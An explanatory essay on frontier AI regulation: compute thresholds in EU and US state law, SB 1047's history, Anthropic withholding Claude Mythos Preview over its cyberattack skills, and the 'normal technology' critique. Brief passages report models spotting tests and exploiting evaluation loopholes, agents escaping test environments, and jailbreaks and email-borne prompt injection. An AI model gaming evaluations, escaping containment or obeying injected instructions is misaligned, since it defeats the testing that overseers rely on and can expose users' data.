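# Regulating frontier AI models separately from ordinary AI

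## What is a frontier model, and how does ordinary AI law work?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that place duties on the companies developing such models, regardless of how their customers use them. Most AI law instead regulates products and decisions, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a doctor read a scan, and the capability of the underlying model hardly matters.

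### Models, training and compute

A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, so companies can build it into many products. Researchers often call it a foundation model. Narrow AI does one job or works in one field. For example, it might score loan applications or design proteins.

A language model consists mostly of parameters, adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set these numbers by training the model on enormous quantities of text, split into tokens that are each a word or part of a word. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single model trained this way can translate, answer questions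 and complete computer code. Developers don't program these abilities individually. They discover many of them by testing the finished model, and some only after release.

Legislators wanted something they could measure, and most settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A standard estimate for language models is

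C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the arithmetic of a training step. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. With 17 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives figures close to three that matter in law.

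| Parameters | Compute | What the figure means in law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 10²³ FLOP | EU: a sign that the model is general-purpose |
| 100 billion | about 10²⁵ FLOP | EU: above this, a presumption of systemic risk |
| 1 trillion | about 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York, Illinois: above this, a frontier model |

Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on training compute because it combines model size and the amount of data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and does not rely on it alone. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech or only play chess is not a general-purpose model.

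### Rules about uses

The EU AI Act covers both models and uses, and it distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act sorts systems by risk, which depends largely on their purpose. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (with medical and safety exceptions), and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems carry no duties; when the Commission drafted its proposal, it estimated their share at 85%.

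A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists specific uses in sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have to meet EU safety law. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, use suitable data and make human oversight possible.

The classification depends on the details of a product's purpose, as the worked examples in the European Commission's *Employment* show. Software that ranks CVs for a recruiter is high-risk. Software that only schedules the interviews could run on the same model, but it falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. A tool that helps an applicant tailor a CV could also run on that model, but it is outside the high-risk category because the applicant uses it without the employer's involvement.

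Colorado regulates uses of AI without ranking them by risk. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaced the state's 2024 AI act and dropped its category of high-risk systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. These are decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The definition does not depend on how much compute went into the technology.

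Rules of this sort can be tailored to specific harms because the regulator knows what the tool does and whom it might hurt. But they don't apply until someone has chosen a use for the tool.

They have also been slow to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties a few weeks before the first of them were due. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment did not change the starting date for general-purpose models, 2 August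 2025. So in December 2026 none of the high-risk duties apply to a CV-ranking tool in the EU, but the developer of a new general-purpose model inside it already has obligations. Colorado's duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays them.

### Rules about models

Rules about models apply earlier, when a developer trains or releases a general-purpose model and no one yet knows how it will be used. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The US state laws rely mainly on published safety policies and incident reports. These laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

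The state frontier laws are not meant to address discrimination or misuse of personal data. Maldonado defends this separation in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, arguing that civil-rights and privacy rules apply to how people use a system, that frontier rules apply to how developers build a model, and that mixing them would turn "frontier" into a catch-all. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted frontier regulation to supplement the rules on current AI systems, not replace them.

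Suppose a large developer releases a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A recruitment-software company builds it into a product that ranks CVs, and the product turns out to mark down applicants with disabilities. This is a serious wrong to those applicants, but it is nothing like a mass-casualty event, and the state frontier laws do not cover it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does cover it, and counts job applicants who live in the state as protected consumers. From January the employer will have to tell applicants about the tool, explain its role in plain language within 30 days of a rejection, and let them ask for a human to reconsider. The software company will have to give the employer documentation of the product's known limitations.

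Another company builds the same model into a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision. Writing software is not among the uses in Annex III, and the agent does not make decisions about anyone's job or loan. The use rules therefore require very little, perhaps only a notice in the EU that the user is dealing with a machine. But a criminal might use such an agent to attack a hospital's network, so the duties on the model's developer matter here. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated as a systemic risk, and the developer of such a model must consider agentic use when managing its risks.

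Sexton (2026) is less confident. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton argues that rules on models will not cover products such as OpenAI Codex, because these are agentic systems and not models. This is only partly right for the EU, where the Commission applies both sets of rules to agents, and the duties on a model continue after someone builds it into a product. A fault in the product itself could still fall outside the rules, for instance if a coding agent has far more access to a customer's computers than it needs.

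### How the separate rules came about

- **2023:** Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, registration and possibly licensing (prior government approval) for frontier models.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
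- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law centred on transparency.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which amendments in March 2026 bring close to California's wording.
- **June 2026:** A presidential order calls for voluntary government access to top models before release, and the Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw two models until July.
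- **July 2026:** Illinois enacts SB 315, with the same compute threshold as California.
- **2026:** A bipartisan draft in the US House, the Great American AI Act, would add a federal definition.

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government if they were developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. No model on the market had yet crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. According to Maldonado, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

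SB 1047 went much further. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and required them to build in a way to shut the models down completely. It would also have required cloud-computing companies to monitor customers' AI development. Critics worried about open-source developers, who cannot easily shut down copies of a model that other people are running, and saw the cloud provision as surveillance.

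The bill's scope also changed as it moved through the legislature. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, *or* any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the first wording was meant to include cheap but capable models, while the second was meant to exclude cheap ones. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This was the argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models. The same month, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and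 the bills that followed dropped liability in favour of disclosure.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

That advice became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Sexton uses the same relative definition. The European Commission similarly ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", but it also includes other models with an equivalent impact. A definition by rank keeps the group small, but its members change quickly. Bommasani and colleagues gave eight examples in March 2025 and Sexton counted seven frontier models in May 2026, and no model is on both lists. A law that went by rank alone would therefore stop covering models once newer ones overtook them, even though they were no safer than before.

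Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by their possible danger, as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose, including risk assessment before release, have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Executive Order 14110 used a similar definition, and it counted a model as dangerous even when the developer had added safeguards against misuse. Defining the frontier by possible danger comes closest to what people worry about, but it is also the hardest approach to apply, because a developer and a regulator may honestly disagree about what a model could do. Anderljung and colleagues also concede that their wording is too imprecise for a statute.

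A compute threshold avoids that argument because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and know which rules will apply. But it uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, one of the eight models that Bommasani and colleagues named, has about 32 billion parameters. By the formula above, it would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly thirty times the quantity in the table. It counted as a frontier model by rank but fell far below the threshold that California adopted six months later. Grok 3, on the same list, qualified under both definitions.

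## Why regulate the most capable models separately?

Anderljung and colleagues think rules on how AI is used are valuable but argue that they will miss some of the most severe risks from frontier models. They give three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so part of the case for regulation came from within the industry.

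### The three problems

A model's average error at predicting the next token falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but individual skills improve less regularly. Anderljung and colleagues cite unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as abilities that emerged quite suddenly as language models got bigger. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. The argument for regulating the most capable models separately doesn't depend on them, because a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone can test, and people keep improving models after release by fine-tuning them (training them further on specialised data) or connecting them to tools such as search engines. Users also found that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems.

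Rules on how AI is used are hard to write for capabilities that nobody has discovered yet, because a regulator needs to know roughly who will use a tool and for what. A regulator can write rules for hospitals or power companies, but not for the unknown people who will exploit such a capability, and the criminals among them would ignore the rules anyway. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release.

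A developer that finds a dangerous capability can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users have repeatedly found "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email containing text that could make an AI assistant send its owner's data to a stranger. Many skills have both good and bad uses, so a developer can't simply remove them. Safeguards also have to work against capabilities that the developer missed. How a model is released therefore matters a great deal, because a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it when something goes wrong.

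The third problem is that this option can disappear. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Rivals can also reproduce a capability independently. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Someone can also steal a model before its release, so Anderljung and colleagues want security requirements to begin during development.

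In the worst case, a developer overlooks a model's dangerous skill, the developer's safeguards don't cover that skill, and by the time someone notices, criminals have copies of the model that no regulator can recall.

Even so, Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for activities where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. In 2023, they thought licensing could be excessive for existing models.

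### Who bears the harm and who has the information

An attack planned with the help of an AI model can take down a hospital's network, even if the hospital never bought anything from the model's developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. Kolt (2024) argues that developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause, and that they face heavy pressure to outpace competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company has less reason to prevent one than the industry as a whole does.

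Outsiders also know much less than the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one. Similarly, customers won't reward a company for managing its AI carefully if they cannot see how carefully it does so. An audit helps customers tell the difference, partly because it is hard to fake.

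Finally, regulators would have few developers to supervise. Training a frontier model is expensive, and only 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. A regulator can get to know a dozen companies far more easily than millions of users. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on there being few developers. If millions of people could build such models, they write, regulating uses and defending against attacks might make more sense.

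These economic points would justify some regulation of many industries, from chemicals to banking. But whether regulation should begin before release depends on the three problems, and the evidence about them is much better now than in 2023.

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, mainly because of the model's skill at cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software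 that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and chain them into complete attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned the bugs it had found in the Firefox browser into a seriously harmful attack 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time, according to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's findings.

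The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

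The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it was unable to say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. In October 2026 it widened access by introducing three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks, but the newest version in the series is still limited to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

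No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, didn't require it either, according to the model's system card (a report on its abilities and safety). The system card also rates the overall catastrophic risk from the model as low. A competitor with the same test results could have released its model to everyone.

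### How well the premises have held up

Mythos Preview partly confirms the first premise. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so progress on ordinary, useful abilities produced a dangerous one. But this was hardly a surprise. The AI Security Institute had been measuring rapid improvement in cyber skills for years, and Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable and discovered the danger before release.

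The greater worry now is that tests will miss what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. These problems strengthen the case for examining models carefully before release, but they also make passing the tests weaker proof of safety than a legislator might assume.

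Release is also a late point to intervene. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. It first held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Agents at some developers have since escaped test environments, so the concern was reasonable.

The second premise looks weaker than it did in 2023, at least for models on a developer's own servers. In the system card for two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that breaking their cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. This is a company's assessment of its own product, but outside testers also tried to break the safeguards. If other developers can build equally strong safeguards, releasing a dangerous model with them may be better than withholding it. The law would then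 need to ensure that developers build them. This reasoning does not extend to open-weight models, because someone running a downloaded copy can remove filters and retrain the model.

The third premise has held up best. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. By May 2026, even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent critics of restrictions, put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber skills will arrive soon. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #165* that unauthorised users from an online forum had also got into Mythos, despite its restricted access.

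The rapid spread of capabilities makes early action more urgent but limits what it can achieve. If cheap models soon match today's frontier, supervising a dozen companies will delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but not prevent it. The delay can still be useful. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. Anthropic did much the same on a larger scale, and the value of those months of delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix.

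### The evidence dilemma

Legislators have to decide how much of this evidence is enough to act on. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

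Both dangers are real. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that premature rules could become hard to change. They mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold, but noted that better algorithms would make models below any fixed threshold more capable over time. President Biden's executive order and three state laws have since used that rough figure, making it difficult to avoid.

A government that acts late may end up with bad rules, because it has to write them in a hurry and cannot assemble a competent regulator in a few weeks. Researchers at LawAI, a legal research institute, argue that building the capacity to govern highly advanced AI will take years, so society cannot wait until such AI exists to begin. The US government's response to Mythos supports their argument. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific authority to block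 the model and no set criteria for doing so, and relied on informal pressure instead. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

Bommasani and colleagues suggest two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to accept evidence besides past harm, including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies. By that standard, the AI Security Institute's results count as evidence even though no one has shown that Mythos Preview caused a disaster. The other is to pass rules that generate evidence, such as disclosure requirements and incident reporting, and to include ways to revise thresholds.

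This works well for rules about information, since a government can drop an unnecessary report with little harm done. It doesn't settle what to do about a power to block a model. A government that uses such a power too early could keep a valuable product from the public for no good reason. But a government without one may discover the need for it only when a dangerous model is about to be released.

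### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this approach. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should focus on how people use it. As Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, summarises their reasoning, turning a better model into a useful product takes longer than inventing the model, and getting organisations to adopt the product takes longer still.

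Their argument about misuse is that whether a task is harmful depends on its context. This argument doesn't rely on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. The criminal might use AI to collect personal details from social media and then write a persuasive email. Each task is innocent in itself, and nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether it is for marketing or fraud. Controls on the model will therefore either block legitimate work or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work better, and they work no matter who or what wrote the email.

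Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to larger threats. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials as well as information, so Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict dangerous materials and screen orders for them. In cybersecurity, they expect better tools to favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Limiting powerful models to a few companies would deprive defenders of those tools, and the whole strategy would fail if someone stole or reproduced a model. They prefer "resilience", a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover.

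They also object on grounds of legitimacy. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary enormously, and there are no comparable past events to base them on. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI is a poor target for regulation because it is so general and adaptable. A developer cannot manage the risks of every possible use. This is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for a biased hiring product that someone else built with its model. It is a weaker reason not to require the developer to check whether the model can write working cyberattacks, because the developer can run that check without knowing who the customers will be.

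Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a hard case for the optimism about cybersecurity in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute. The essay points out that automated tools have been superhuman at finding vulnerabilities for years, that they have been freely available, and that defenders benefited. But Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to *exploit* flaws, and the model also found at least one flaw that those tools had missed millions of times. Defenders may still gain the advantage in the end, but they need time to fix what such a model finds. In this case, they got that time because Anthropic restricted access.

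The May essay acknowledges some of this. It was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is abnormal because its risks can be unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by setting out what makes an intervention extraordinary:

- It restricts activity because of anticipated harm that no one has yet demonstrated.
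- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a tool that a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal democratic processes, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild, and agree that it could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They write that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They expect real danger to schools, hospitals and power grids, and admit that governments have done too little to build resilience.

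They still oppose licensing and restrictions on open-weight models, and warn that governments trying to stop the spread of AI will need ever more control over research and publication. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the core of their thesis is a view of how AI and society affect each other, not a specific prediction about AI's effects. This makes the thesis harder to refute with one striking model. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies. It still says that their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenders while attackers speed up would be dangerous.

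The two sides disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric. Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which they expect to help whichever view of AI is correct. Their objection is therefore weak against laws that mainly require disclosure, such as California's, but much stronger against licensing. If capabilities spread within months while a hospital takes years to improve its security, restrictions on release cannot be the main defence.

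### Existing law and liability

Some critics see no need for new rules and think governments should enforce the laws they have. *Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, points out that fraud law already covers deception with AI and that civil-rights law prohibits discriminatory outcomes whether a person or a machine produces them. The risk of being sued for harm also gives developers a reason to be careful, without a regulator having to predict what will go wrong.

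This is convincing for many ordinary harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds far less evidence of distorted incentives where accidents are frequent and small, or where a product fails its own users. Companies see such accidents often enough to learn from them and can usually pay for the damage.

Catastrophes are different, partly because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer has $1 billion in assets. The expected damage is

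1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

but the developer's expected loss is only

1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million.

If the company considered only its own finances, it would refuse to spend $2 million on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth fifty times that amount to society. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. According to the same paper, insurance should help with smaller frontier developers. The problem is less acute for the largest developers because they control enormous assets, but insurers could do little about what remains of it.

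A victim must also prove who caused the harm. An attacker might use several models along with ordinary hacking tools, and the records showing what each contributed may belong to the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to rules based on predicted risk, but they list uncertainty about causation and the danger of discouraging useful technology among liability's limitations. Some harms are also too serious for compensation to remedy, and Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate only models that could cause such harms.

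*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that liability rules are also needed where outsiders bear large costs and cannot see what a company is doing, because disclosure alone will not give the company enough reason to take care. If so, the US state laws may fall short, since they rely mainly on disclosure. A published safety policy may make a developer's negligence easier to prove, but it does not make the developer pay for the damage.

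### Present harms

Other critics worry about priorities, because discriminatory hiring software is already hurting people, while a mass-casualty attack using a frontier model remains only a possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance are far more important than catastrophic scenarios. These harms arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends, and they don't require a rogue model or a terrorist.

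Attention seems to be shifting toward the most capable models. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and left the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models. Colorado narrowed its law on automated decisions two months before Illinois passed its frontier law.

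That sequence does not show that concern about catastrophe pushed the other protections aside. The EU gave practical reasons for its delay, and Colorado's legislature never had to choose between its own law and the one in Illinois. Legislators can regulate both frontier models and the uses of AI, and those who proposed frontier rules asked them to do so. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, agrees with Anderljung and colleagues that frontier rules should complement rules on uses. But time and expertise are limited, and legislators who have passed a frontier law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

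Licensing could give a few companies control of the most capable models, a problem that would be harder to resolve by passing more laws. Narayanan and Kapoor count the concentration of power among the harms that most need attention. Anderljung and colleagues concede the risk and would combine licensing with both powers to prevent abuses of market dominance and government support for wide access to low-risk, highly beneficial systems.

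## How do training-compute thresholds work, and where do they fail?

A government that wants to examine the most capable models before release needs a way to find them. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, and most tests would find nothing. A compute threshold sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them, which developers already have to estimate when they book chips.

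### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is currently the best tool for this initial sorting, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, because it depends on how many chips will work for how long. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week of continuous work it performs

312 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

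Even at full speed, about 53,000 of these chips would have to run for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 530,000 to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. Newer chips are faster, but a university or small start-up still can't come close to affording that much computing, so the thresholds exempt them without a special clause. The company that supplies the chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model, although verifying a developer's figures takes more than that.

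Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, because individual skills can improve abruptly. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model. That holds for a given architecture and training method, but developers keep changing both.

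Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to act as a first filter, since compute does not itself measure risk. A developer above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They would let some precautions begin at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

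Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024 after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that a law that measured danger directly would still need some way to choose which models to test. If it required tests of all models, only the largest companies could afford to comply. Other filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, too late for a law meant to catch dangerous capabilities beforehand.

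### The European procedure

The EU's legal test for systemic risk is based on a model's capabilities, and training compute only creates a presumption that the model meets it. A model meets the test if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

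Under Article 52, a company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model crosses the compute threshold or when the company learns that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training has finished. In the same notification, the company can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Maldonado explains that it might show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But the company bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds its arguments too weak.

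The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the training dataset and the number of business users. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* quotes a recital that also mentions the kinds of input and output a model handles and how far it can scale. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons, and must wait another six months if the Commission refuses. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

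In practice the presumption may matter more than the legal test. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the 10²⁵ figure to play a larger role than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs a cutoff to decide which models to examine. The office might then overlook a small developer's surprisingly capable model, even though the Commission has the power to designate that model.

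Companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model raise a separate problem, because there are thousands of them and few could meet a frontier developer's obligations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore suggest treating a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission says this spares the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

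The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, without a new law from the Parliament and the Council. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The consolidated text of July 2026 still contains the original figure.

### The American line

All three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, though California's strictest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally added a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. The draft Great American AI Act and the decree implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act use the same 10²⁶ figure.

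The factor of ten between Europe and America makes a practical difference. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model can exceed the EU's training-compute threshold nearly four times over and still use less than half of California's. A company releasing such a model today would have to notify the European Commission and take on the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

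The two thresholds also work differently. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should be exempt, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it. California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the frontier rules cover every model above it and none below, however capable or harmless the model is. This is easier to administer and lets developers plan, but it relies heavily on a number that, according to Maldonado, has no strong technical basis. SB 53 provides for an annual reassessment, whereas the EU has given the Commission power to change the threshold.

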